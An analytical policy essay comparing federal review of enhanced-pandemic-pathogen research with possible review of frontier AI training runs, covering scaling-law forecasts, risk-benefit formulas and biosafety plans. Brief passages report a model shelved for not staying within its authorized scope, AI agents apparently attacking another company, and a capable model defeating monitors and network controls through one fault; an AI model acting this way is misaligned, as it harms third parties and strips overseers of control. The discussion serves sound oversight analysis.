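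The argument about function depended on which virus the hybrid was compared with. The hybrid was deadlier to mice than Omicron and apparently less deadly than the original. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that eight of ten mice died with the hybrid and six of six with the original, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the original killed every mouse, the experiment also could not have shown a higher death rate for the hybrid.

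Moreover, the university's second reason was a claim about the result, whereas HHS's test concerned what people could anticipate beforehand. Whether the researchers could have anticipated making an enhanced PPP is also unclear, because HHS defined one by its effects in people. Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* suggests that the researchers may not have considered their mice a close enough stand-in.

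Independent experts also gave different assessments. In the New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022), Syra Madad, a member of the federal biosecurity advisory board, said the study appeared to meet the criteria for P3CO review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, considered the risk fairly low because the coronavirus in circulation had already evolved well beyond both parent strains. These assessments are compatible, since an experiment can warrant review and then pass it.

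Other laboratories handled similar work differently. Two virologists at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute consulted NIAID before starting nearly identical experiments, according to Scientific American. NIAID and the institute's biosafety committee agreed to the work, provided the team would stop and report if the virus became significantly more harmful in animals or better at multiplying in cells. FDA scientists also made hybrids with Omicron, and the agency decided that the study fell outside P3CO because the scientists wanted to understand the virus, not make it more potent. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that any research that might foreseeably enhance such a pathogen needs review. His reading fits the 2017 text better, because the text mentions the researcher's purpose only in the exclusions for surveillance and vaccines.

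Vague rules can suppress harmless work too. David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that he had scaled back one line of research and withheld its findings because he worried about how NIAID officials would see it. NIH said in 2022 that it was examining whether the Boston study fell under P3CO, and the study isn't among the four projects HHS lists as reviewed.

The 2024 guidance would have settled some of this, because the Boston team would have known which comparison to make. A hybrid of two pathogens with pandemic potential could need review if it might be worse than at least one of its parents. By then officials no longer classed either coronavirus strain as a pathogen with pandemic potential, but they warned that making Omicron more virulent could produce an enhanced pathogen.

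### What a training plan lets a reader forecast

A training plan contains similar clues. The base model corresponds to the starting organism, the rewarded tasks indicate the traits under study, and the evaluations correspond to the animal tests.

The Boston dispute suggests that the plan should state which models the developer is comparing the new one with, since a new model may be more capable than the base model, less capable than a competitor's product, and still more dangerous than anything the developer has put to use. The plan should also cover tools that come from outside the run, such as software that lets the model operate a computer. And it should say whether the original forecast still applies if staff think of new training tasks in week five. Zimmer and Mueller found that officials generally did not apply the P3CO rules to experiments that scientists conceived after receiving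 a grant.

AI developers can forecast one quantity, the loss, more precisely than virologists can forecast the results of their experiments. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better.

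*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in each of compute, data and the number of parameters (weights), provided the other two are not the bottleneck. When compute was used efficiently, the exponent was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

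L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The researchers estimated the constants from their runs, with α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Doubling the parameters shrinks the middle term by about a fifth and leaves the other two unchanged. OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

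### Why loss does not settle which abilities appear

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Only a small part of that text requires skill at finding software faults, so a model can become much better at finding them while its loss hardly changes. Two models with the same loss can also have different skills if they learned from different data.

Long tasks add another difficulty, because a small, gradual improvement at each step can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time, with independent errors, will finish about 13 percent of its attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish about 90 percent.

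Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when researchers give partial credit. Forecasters can follow the smooth partial-credit score and calculate the all-or-nothing score from it, but only if they know how many steps the real task takes and whether the model can recover from its mistakes. A reviewer worried about computer break-ins also needs the all-or-nothing score, because a break-in that fails at the last step is still a failure.

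Attempts to forecast benchmark scores directly have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance scaled predictably on only 39 percent of the tasks. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the scaling pattern.

Forecasts of the whole field's progress can be more accurate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. Anthropic reported 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was reasonably close, about six points too high. But the forecast was for the best result from any developer by a given date. A reviewer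 with one training plan needs to know what that run will produce, and a trend across developers gives only a rough starting guess.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The formulas above describe pretraining, and the imagined run consists of reinforcement learning. The closest equivalent is probably *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

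R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the computing used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computing at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. In both cases the later measurements followed the prediction closely. When they repeated a run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by about two percentage points.

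This is impressive, but it has two limits for a reviewer. First, the held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so the result supports a forecast of the skill that earns the reward. It is much weaker evidence about a skill that the model picks up along the way, which is often what a safety reviewer wants to know about. Second, the long forecasts were based on the early part of the same run and reached two to three times as far as the data. If the imagined developer uses its computing power evenly over time, four weeks of results might support a forecast for week eight, and six weeks of results a forecast for week twelve. Before week one, the developer would have to rely on small pilot runs, and Khatri and colleagues found that a method that looks better at small scale can have a lower performance ceiling.

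### Two OpenAI models in 2026

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the level below Critical, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical.

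OpenAI does not appear to have published a forecast made before Astra's training, so what it expected is unknown. Depending on when training began, a reviewer might have known that an earlier model was at or near High and that each generation was getting better at this kind of work. That would have given Critical a non-trivial likelihood, which is enough to send the plan to review under the pathogen definitions of 2024 and 2026. It would not have shown whether Astra or some later model would reach Critical.

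"Reasonably anticipated" was meant to pick out a few unusual experiments from thousands of ordinary grants, but almost any plan to train a frontier model more capable than its predecessors would meet it. The phrase is therefore a tolerable reason to review AI training runs but a poor way to choose which ones to review.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is about behavior more than capability. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Again there seems to be no public forecast from before the run, though OpenAI presumably expected the model to pass its tests when it planned the release. In July, OpenAI had found that agents running on earlier models had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according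 to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A reviewer who knew of that attack could have named the danger, although Astra's training may have started before the attack was discovered. None of the scaling work above provides a way to predict how often a particular new model will exceed its instructions.

### Replacing one long forecast with several short ones

A developer can reply that it doesn't need to predict at the start what training will produce by week twelve, because it can train for a while, test a checkpoint, and continue only if the results are acceptable. The Texas virologists had a simple version of this arrangement, and the 2024 guidance required any laboratory to halt if an unexpected result made its work subject to the rules.

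Anthropic set out a more detailed version in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which it has since rewritten. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods, increased fourfold. It aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model that barely passed would still be safe after a sixfold increase. The margin had to be larger than the interval between tests, or a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next. Choosing the margin still requires a forecast, but only slightly beyond a model that people have already examined.

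I would trust that kind of forecast much further than one for a whole run.

Staged testing has its own weaknesses, however. A checkpoint already exists by the time it fails a test, just as a virus is already in the laboratory when a virologist stops work after a surprising result. Testers can also miss an ability if they give the model poor tools or too little time.

Testing also takes time. OpenAI took more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to a declaration about Astra, with the model available to study throughout. If the imagined developer kept training while it spent three weeks examining the week-eight checkpoint, it would have the week-eleven model before it had the results. To avoid this, it would have to pause training or set its warning level low enough to allow for three more weeks of improvement.

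### The forecast in the imagined run

P3CO's question to the funding agency applies to a training plan with little change. A reviewer would ask which dangerous capabilities experts would expect the run to produce with non-trivial likelihood. As the Boston case shows, the developer has to name the capabilities and the comparison.

The evidence is better for the early weeks than for the late ones, as with the narrower promise about network break-ins. Base-model tests, pilot runs and the record of earlier models could support a fairly specific claim about week four. For week twelve, they support little more than a forecast of the scores that training rewards and a list of dangers to watch for. Evidence about whether the finished model will stay within its instructions is weaker still.

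A reviewer could act on evidence of this quality by approving the run in stages. The first approval might cover weeks one to four. The developer would then submit the week-four test results with a new forecast for week eight, and staff would not use the week-eight checkpoint until its own tests were complete. The last four weeks would need a further approval. The forecast would then be meaningfully comparable to its P3CO counterpart, provided the developer accepts that it cannot get approval for all twelve weeks with the plan it submits before week one.

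## Weighing risks against benefits

Predicting what an experiment will produce isn't enough to decide whether to run it. To meet the third of the eight criteria, an applicant also had to argue that the benefits justified the risks. HHS didn't define "justified" or give a method for comparing a small chance of many deaths with a gain in knowledge.

The argument has four steps:

1. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
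2. Making or studying it would give society knowledge that helps it prepare.
3. With safeguards in place, the remaining risk of an accident or misuse is small.
4. The benefit is large enough to justify that risk.

The second step depends on the first, although the first is an odd condition for funding because it seems to reward dangerous proposals. If a pathogen could never arise outside a laboratory, making it creates a danger without preparing anyone for a natural one. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had recommended a stricter version, which required scientific evidence that the pathogen could arise by natural processes. HHS's wording doesn't mention natural processes, so a virus that could start a pandemic only by escaping from the laboratory that made it is arguably a "credible source" too. An applicant could therefore, in principle, meet the criterion by proposing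 to create the threat.

The fourth step is a value judgment, so someone can accept the first three and still reject it. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) bases its standard on the Nuremberg Code, the postwar statement of ethics for experiments on people. Lipsitch and Galvani read the Code as allowing scientists to put human life at risk only if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and no safer method would provide them. HHS had a separate criterion for safer methods. The rest of the standard is close to HHS's third criterion, except that the benefits must be humanitarian, and satisfying scientific curiosity would not obviously count.

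### What applicants had to answer

The U.S. government's 2024 guidance listed questions for an institution's review committee to answer. The questions about misuse covered what someone could do with the results, how much skill and equipment it would take, how soon it could happen, and whether similar information was already public. The committee also had to consider whether existing drugs and vaccines would limit the harm.

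To assess the benefits, officials asked which identified problem the research would help solve, who would use the knowledge, how broadly it would apply and when. To weigh the benefits against the risks, the committee then had to consider whether people could more readily use the results for surveillance and medicines than to cause harm, and what the evidence was. It also had to consider whether the benefit depended on other research succeeding first, and whether the planned safeguards would measurably reduce the risk.

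Another question was who would receive the benefits and who would bear the risks. A laboratory gains publications and grants, and the public may eventually gain a better vaccine, but an escaped virus could kill people in countries that had no say in the experiment.

Officials accepted that most answers would be qualitative, using phrases such as "highly likely" or "with great difficulty", because risks and benefits are hard to express in comparable units. Such answers may work for many proposals, but two careful committees could both write "unlikely" and mean very different probabilities, as two public calculations about the H5N1 experiments had already shown.

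### One formula, two sets of inputs

The first calculation appeared eight weeks after the White House paused funding. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, wanted numbers to replace assurances that particular laboratories were safe. They multiplied probability by consequence, as an insurer would:

D = p × s × (N × a × f)

D is the expected number of deaths from one year of work, p is the chance that a worker catches the virus during that year, and s is the chance that this infection then spreads out of control. The bracket gives the number of deaths in a pandemic, which is the world's population (N) times the share of people infected (a) times the share of those infected who die (f).

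For p they used two sources. Reports to US authorities from 2004 to 2010 recorded four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level of containment) over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. NIAID's own laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. For s they took a range of 5 to 60 percent from models of how flu spreads. Past flu pandemics had infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion when they wrote. For f they assumed a range from 1 percent, for a greatly weakened virus, to the 60 percent or so seen in known human cases of H5N1.

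They concluded that each laboratory-year of this work carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. The paper incorrectly gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths; its lowest inputs (24 percent of 7 billion people infected, 1 percent of whom die) give about 17 million. The error doesn't seem to have affected the conclusion, because a 0.01 percent chance of 17 million deaths gives an expected toll of 1,700, close to the printed minimum of 2,000.

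Fouchier, whose laboratory had done one of the two original experiments, replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). He objected that historical averages did not account for the precautions at Erasmus Medical Center, and he changed the formula's inputs while keeping its structure.

He began with the same US reports but counted by person. None of the infections was viral, so he put the rate of viral infection below 1 in 70,000 person-years. He divided this by 10 because his staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, had extensive training and handled animals in pairs. He then multiplied by 0.35 because the staff had received a vaccine with an assumed efficacy of 65 percent, and by 0.2 because immediate antiviral treatment would prevent 80 percent of the remaining infections. The result was about 1 infection in 10 million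 years for each worker, or about 1 in a million years for a laboratory of ten people.

For s, Fouchier started with the same 5 to 60 percent and divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus. He divided by 100 again because quarantine would cut an infected person's contacts from about 100 to at most one. Finally, he halved the result because the viruses spread less easily than pandemic flu.

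| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | at least 1 in 500 | under 1 in 1 million |
| Infection, per worker-year | 1 in 100 | under 1 in 10 million |
| Uncontrolled spread after an infection | 5% to 60% | under 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
| Share of the world infected | 24% to 38% | lower, no figure given |
| Deaths among those infected | 1% to 60% | lower, no figure given |
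| Escape and spread, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 33 billion |

Fouchier called the risk negligible, noting that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

### Where the gap comes from

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million per laboratory-year. The spread terms differ by a factor of 20,000 and the infection terms by a factor of 2,000, so the larger disagreement is about what happens after a worker catches the virus. If the comparison starts from NIAID's figure for each worker, the infection terms differ by a factor of 100,000 and become the larger disagreement.

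The gap comes mostly from Fouchier's adjustments for safeguards and for the virus itself, and little of it comes from the accident records. In the laboratory-year comparison, those adjustments account for a factor of nearly 3 million, while his different way of counting and his smaller staff account for a factor of about 14. The two largest adjustments each divide his estimate by 100, and he had no measurement of either effect at his own laboratory.

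Multiplying the adjustments together also assumes that each safeguard works whether or not the others have failed. Several of them depend on someone noticing the exposure, and a worker who doesn't know about it won't take antivirals or go into quarantine. Suppose one infection in twenty goes unnoticed. Fouchier's lowest starting value of 5 percent falls to 1.5 percent after his halving for a less transmissible virus and a 40 percent reduction for vaccination. If an unnoticed infection has that chance of leading to uncontrolled spread, the chance across all infections is at least 0.075 percent, about 300 times his lowest figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the unnoticed cases.

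Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015) made a related point by citing three recent lapses at CDC, in which staff took dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Fouchier's cabinets and vaccinated workers could do little to protect people in another building who received a mislabeled sample.

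Lipsitch and Inglesby also corrected Fouchier's statistics. If no event is seen in n years of observation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level. This correction triples Fouchier's starting figure, which makes little difference to a 40-million-fold gap. A more serious problem is that his 70,000 person-years include people who worked with bacteria or at other containment levels, so nobody knows how many of those years are relevant. They added that the historical rate already reflected vaccines and prompt treatment for many of the pathogens in the records, so Fouchier counted those protections twice when he subtracted them again. They thought that receiving both would reduce a person's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, more realistically than Fouchier's factor of 100.

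In April 2015, Fouchier answered another critic, Lynn Klotz, in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*. He agreed that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some avian flu viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from removing a virus maliciously. But he complained that Klotz had not shown how to adjust the numbers for the safeguards that Fouchier's laboratory had.

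This is a fair complaint, because a review of one proposal should consider the laboratory that will do the work. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed reasons why their figures might be too high, including better-than-average containment, and their estimate is probably too pessimistic for Erasmus. Fouchier's estimate of one event in 33 billion years is much harder to believe, because it leaves almost no room for a mistake in the model itself. Even a one-in-a-million chance that he overlooked a way for the virus to escape would matter more than the risk he calculated.

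A reviewer could have used the dispute to decide what evidence to ask for next. Data on how often workers fail to notice exposures would have narrowed the disagreement more than another decade of national accident reports. Because the later P3CO files are not public, outsiders can't tell whether HHS's reviewers had either kind of data. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, called for the government to publish the content of such reviews in advance.

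### What the commissioned assessment could measure

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a quantitative assessment directed by people with no personal stake in the result. During the pause, NIH commissioned one from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to inform the advisory board. The firm's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) is about a thousand pages long.

Gryphon could estimate relative risk by modeling how an accident might lead to an outbreak and comparing the expected harm from a modified virus with that from a natural strain in the same laboratory. Many uncertain quantities, such as how often people make mistakes, affect both estimates and largely cancel out. The board needed to identify the few types of experiment that add substantially to the danger, and this kind of comparison helps to do that.

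The firm found the data too poor to estimate absolute risk reliably. Laboratories had no common system for reporting accidents, and information about human error in high containment was scarce. The firm relied more on past cases and judgment to assess theft and deliberate release, and it described benefits in words. So the assessment could show that one experiment was riskier than another, but it could not show that either was worth doing, because that requires absolute risk and benefit to be measured on the same scale.

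### Disputes about the benefit

The benefits were no easier to assess. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments hoped that public health agencies would watch for the same genetic changes in wild birds and people, and act early when they appeared. CDC experts said they had sent teams to Cambodia partly because of such changes.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the markers predicted much. The flu strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs, so a surveillance system that relied on it might have directed attention to other strains. Fouchier had argued in his defense that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but three out of four warnings based on them would be false alarms. An applicant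 who argues that the product won't behave in people as it does in the laboratory therefore weakens the case for making it.

Virologists disagreed about which benefit mattered. A post on the blog virology.ws argued that promising better surveillance and vaccines had been a mistake, because the real value of the work was in explaining how flu viruses come to spread through the air. That claim is easier to support, since the experiments did produce such knowledge. But a reviewer still has to decide how much risk to the public that knowledge can justify.

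Applicants also had to choose what to compare the research with. Lipsitch and Inglesby compared a risky flu experiment with whatever else the same money would buy, such as safer virology or work on a universal vaccine, and argued that only the additional benefit should count. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes this as a comparison of marginal benefits. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to "Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?"*, called it misleading to treat the budget as fixed, because public worry about pandemic flu might well bring in more money. They may be right about the extra money, but the comparison still applies unless that money is available only for the risky experiment, because a funder could spend it on something else.

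### The same formula for a training run

For the imagined twelve-week run, the formula would read:

expected harm = expected number of serious incidents × chance that an incident gets past the developer's controls × harm if it does

The first term should include at least two kinds of incident. Someone could steal the weights, or the model could take a harmful action outside its permitted scope while using tools, either in training or when staff use it in their daily work from week eight.

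To estimate the rate of weight theft, a developer needs to divide the number of known thefts by the number of comparable training runs. No public register of runs or thefts exists, and a thief may leave no trace. Even if the industry had completed 100 comparable runs without losing any weights, the theft rate could still be as high as 3 percent per run under the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. There have probably not been 100 comparable runs, because models and attackers both change quickly.

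Harmful actions by the model are easier to study because the developer can run many tests. Suppose the base model attempts 10,000 tasks and never exceeds its instructions. The same rule puts the true rate below 3 in 10,000. If staff then give the model a million tasks between weeks eight and twelve, the test result is still compatible with up to 300 violations, though most would presumably be minor. The larger problem is that staff would be using the week-eight checkpoint, which may behave differently from the base model that passed the test.

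The second term depends on the controls. A developer can estimate part of it by staging violations and counting how many its monitors catch, but it would repeat Fouchier's mistake if it multiplied the safeguards' failure rates as though they were independent. If a monitor misses 1 percent of violations, a restricted network fails to block 1 percent and human reviewers miss 10 percent, the product is 1 in 100,000. But a model that is good at finding software faults might defeat the monitor and the network through the same fault, and the reviewers would then see nothing unusual in the logs. For stolen weights, this term is close to 1 once the copy is outside the developer's systems, because the developer can't recall it.

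The third term has no base rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby could take the share of people infected from past pandemics, and even their uncertain fatality figure drew on human cases of H5N1. The July attack on Hugging Face involved AI agents, but it provides very little evidence of how often a worse incident would follow or how bad it would be. The harm might plausibly range from a few days of repair work at another company to a long failure of hospital or power systems, and nobody has a record of past cases from which to assign probabilities across that range.

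The benefits of a new AI model are somewhat easier to forecast than those of the flu research, because earlier models have users. The developer can measure how much time those users save and what they pay. It would still have to separate benefits to society from its own revenue, and count only the benefits the new model adds beyond those of existing models.

Reviewers can therefore ask HHS's risk-benefit question about a training plan, but before training starts the developer could support only parts of the answer with evidence. Reviewers would do better to ask for relative risk, as Gryphon did. The developer could show how it expects the run to change each term compared with the base model, and which safeguards it will add in response. Those answers could justify refusing the late weeks of training or requiring more monitoring, but they would not establish that the whole run is worth its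 risks.

### A risk term measured after the fact

One term in an AI risk estimate is how much a model could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues measured this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone, then had them attempt laboratory tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus.

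In the AI group, 5.2 percent of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. If the groups were as equal in size as possible, that means four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial also could not rule out a considerable improvement with AI. A rough 95 percent interval runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better, and six points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

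This is much better evidence than an expert's guess, and comparing the models with the internet was right because it isolates what the models add. But the researchers needed finished models to run the trial. They ran it in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by then developers had released more capable systems.

The imagined developer could commission such a trial of its base model before week one, if it were willing to wait for the result. That result would give a starting value for one term, just as data on a parent strain helped virologists. The developer would still have to base its argument about the week-twelve model on the base model's result and a forecast of how much training would add. A trial of the finished model could inform the decision to release it but would come too late for the decision to train it.

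### What developers already write

Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the closest existing documents to a risk-benefit analysis. The company introduced them in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026. They cover what its models can do, the ways serious harm could occur and the safeguards in place, and they give an overall judgment of the risk. They are more useful than a list of test scores because they show which safeguard is meant to address which danger. The reports come out periodically and mainly cover existing models, so they are closer to a progress report on an approved experiment than to a proposal.

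OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) is closer in timing because it concerns training itself. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have long written them. The format would suit the third step of the P3CO argument because it requires the writer to connect each claim about a safeguard to its evidence. A reviewer could then find the equivalent of Fouchier's factor of 10 and check what supports it.

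A safety case in the usual sense has no separate place for benefits. They count only in judging whether a system is "acceptably" safe, because society tolerates some risks from a power station that it would not tolerate from a firework display. British safety law requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This weighs the cost of a safeguard against the safety it adds, but the operator doesn't have to show that the plant itself is worthwhile.

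AI companies usually describe benefits in general terms, such as faster medical research. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of a particular training run's benefits to society that readers could weigh against its risks. HHS asked for that comparison in its third criterion, so even an excellent safety case would give a P3CO reviewer only the risk half of the analysis.

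There are reasons to assess only the risks. Benefits are easy to exaggerate, and a company that expects large profits is poorly placed to judge them. If a reviewer sets a maximum tolerable risk, the developer can't justify exceeding it by promising to cure diseases. But someone has to choose the limit, and any sensible choice depends on how much good people expect from the technology.

### "It will happen anyway"

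Virologists and AI developers both argue that refusing one project would not prevent the danger. For virologists, the reason is that the danger could also come from nature. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's modified virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain, which could suggest that bird flu was already on its way to spreading between people. Fouchier observed that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years over the previous century and concluded that the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory.

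This is probably true, but an accident would add to the natural risk. The comparison with nature helps the applicant only if the research makes natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. One pandemic in 30 years is about a 3.3 percent chance each year. If laboratory and natural pandemics were equally deadly, a laboratory-year of research would have to prevent between 0.3 and 3 percent of one year's natural risk to break even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, and about a billionth of it on Fouchier's. The research could prevent less each year and still break even, because useful knowledge lasts for more than a year. But it would have to prevent more if a laboratory strain of H5N1 were much deadlier than an ordinary pandemic, as it might be.

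For AI developers, the rival source is another developer. The argument is that if a competitor will soon train an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, stopping the careful company makes the world no safer and perhaps less safe. Anthropic has built a version of this argument into its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge in February 2026 to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

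The two arguments differ because AI companies respond to each other, whereas studying bird flu in a Rotterdam laboratory doesn't make the virus mutate faster in nature. Each company can cite the others as its reason to continue, so the threat they describe consists largely of their own plans. A reviewer who accepted this argument from every applicant would approve every training run and help cause the race that each applicant had called inevitable.

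A developer can reply that it doesn't control its competitors and must take their plans as given, whatever their motives. This is a reasonable point for a company deciding alone, and some competitors may be in countries where the reviewer has no authority. The reply has less weight when a regulator reviews every developer in a country, because it can refuse all of them on the same terms, leaving only foreign competitors to consider. Even then, delay has some value because a few extra months can go into testing and defenses.

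In virology, too, an approval can increase the number of future applicants. Lipsitch and Inglesby expected more laboratories around the world to take up pathogen enhancement experiments because of the prestige that the first ones had earned. A reviewer who considers only one laboratory's risk will miss this effect.

The argument also reduces the benefit the developer can claim, because if another company will release an equally capable model three months later, society will have most of the new model's advantages by then anyway. The developer can't use the competitor's model to discount the risks and still claim all the benefits. For the imagined run, a reviewer could ask the developer to name the competitor, its expected release date, and what is known about its safeguards. The developer would then have to use the same competitor and date to estimate both the risks and the benefits.

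## Biosafety plans and the containment of a model in training

Fouchier based his low estimate of the risk on airtight cabinets, vaccinated staff and quarantine. In a biosafety plan, an applicant describes such precautions and gives reviewers reason to trust them. Under P3CO, the biosafety plan was part of the risk mitigation plan. OSTP (2017) wanted agencies to develop the mitigation plan with the institution and the researcher, and to match it to the size of the risk.

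HHS prescribed no headings for biosafety plans, so the best guides to their contents are later documents. One is the U.S. government's 2024 list of possible safety measures. Another is NIH's draft form for reporting accidents (2026), which covers much of what a reviewer would want to know before an accident.

### What a biosafety plan contains

The plan starts with a containment level, which is a standard package of practices, equipment and building features. Its engineering controls are physical barriers, such as ventilated cabinets that keep airborne droplets away from the worker. Gloves, gowns and respirators protect the worker if those barriers fail. The plan also covers training, medical surveillance (health checks that may catch an infection the worker didn't link to the laboratory) and the response to an exposure.

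A reviewer can test such a plan by imagining an accident and checking whether the plan covers it. For example, if an infected animal bites a technician through a glove, the plan should show who trained the technician to handle the animal, which drug a doctor would give, how long the technician would stay away from other people, and who would make these decisions. The reviewer can then ask about anything that is missing.

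The 2024 list of options also included a plan covering the pathogen from creation through storage and any transfer to destruction. The institution had to review its risk mitigation plan at least once a year.

### Biosafety levels 1 to 4

CDC and NIH define four biosafety levels in a joint manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. Each level includes the precautions of the one below. The descriptions in this table follow the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

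| Level | Suitable work | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood organisms not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Standard practices on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | Organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard | Restricted access during work; cabinets or other barriers for procedures that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that may cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Special engineering and design features; training for potentially lethal organisms |
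| BSL-4 | Dangerous organisms that can spread through the air in a laboratory and often kill, or that have no vaccine or treatment | Thorough specialist training; access under the supervisor's control |

BSL-4 also applies to a relative of a BSL-4 organism when nobody knows how easily the relative spreads, so uncertainty is treated as a reason for more containment.

The institution chooses the biosafety level in consultation with the investigator, after assessing the organism and the planned procedures. The same virus may need more protection when staff work with infected animals than when they handle a sealed sample. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself as advisory and says that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. It becomes binding mainly when an agency writes it into the terms of a grant.

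An enhanced pathogen may have no assigned biosafety level because it has never existed before. In that case, the 2024 guidance told institutions to reason from its known properties and its similarity to existing organisms. NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would be stricter about some new organisms. Work on an emerging or novel organism with no established classification or recommended level could need approval from both NIH and the institution's biosafety committee before it began, according to the research training provider CITI Program (2026).

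### Why reviewers can read the plan quickly

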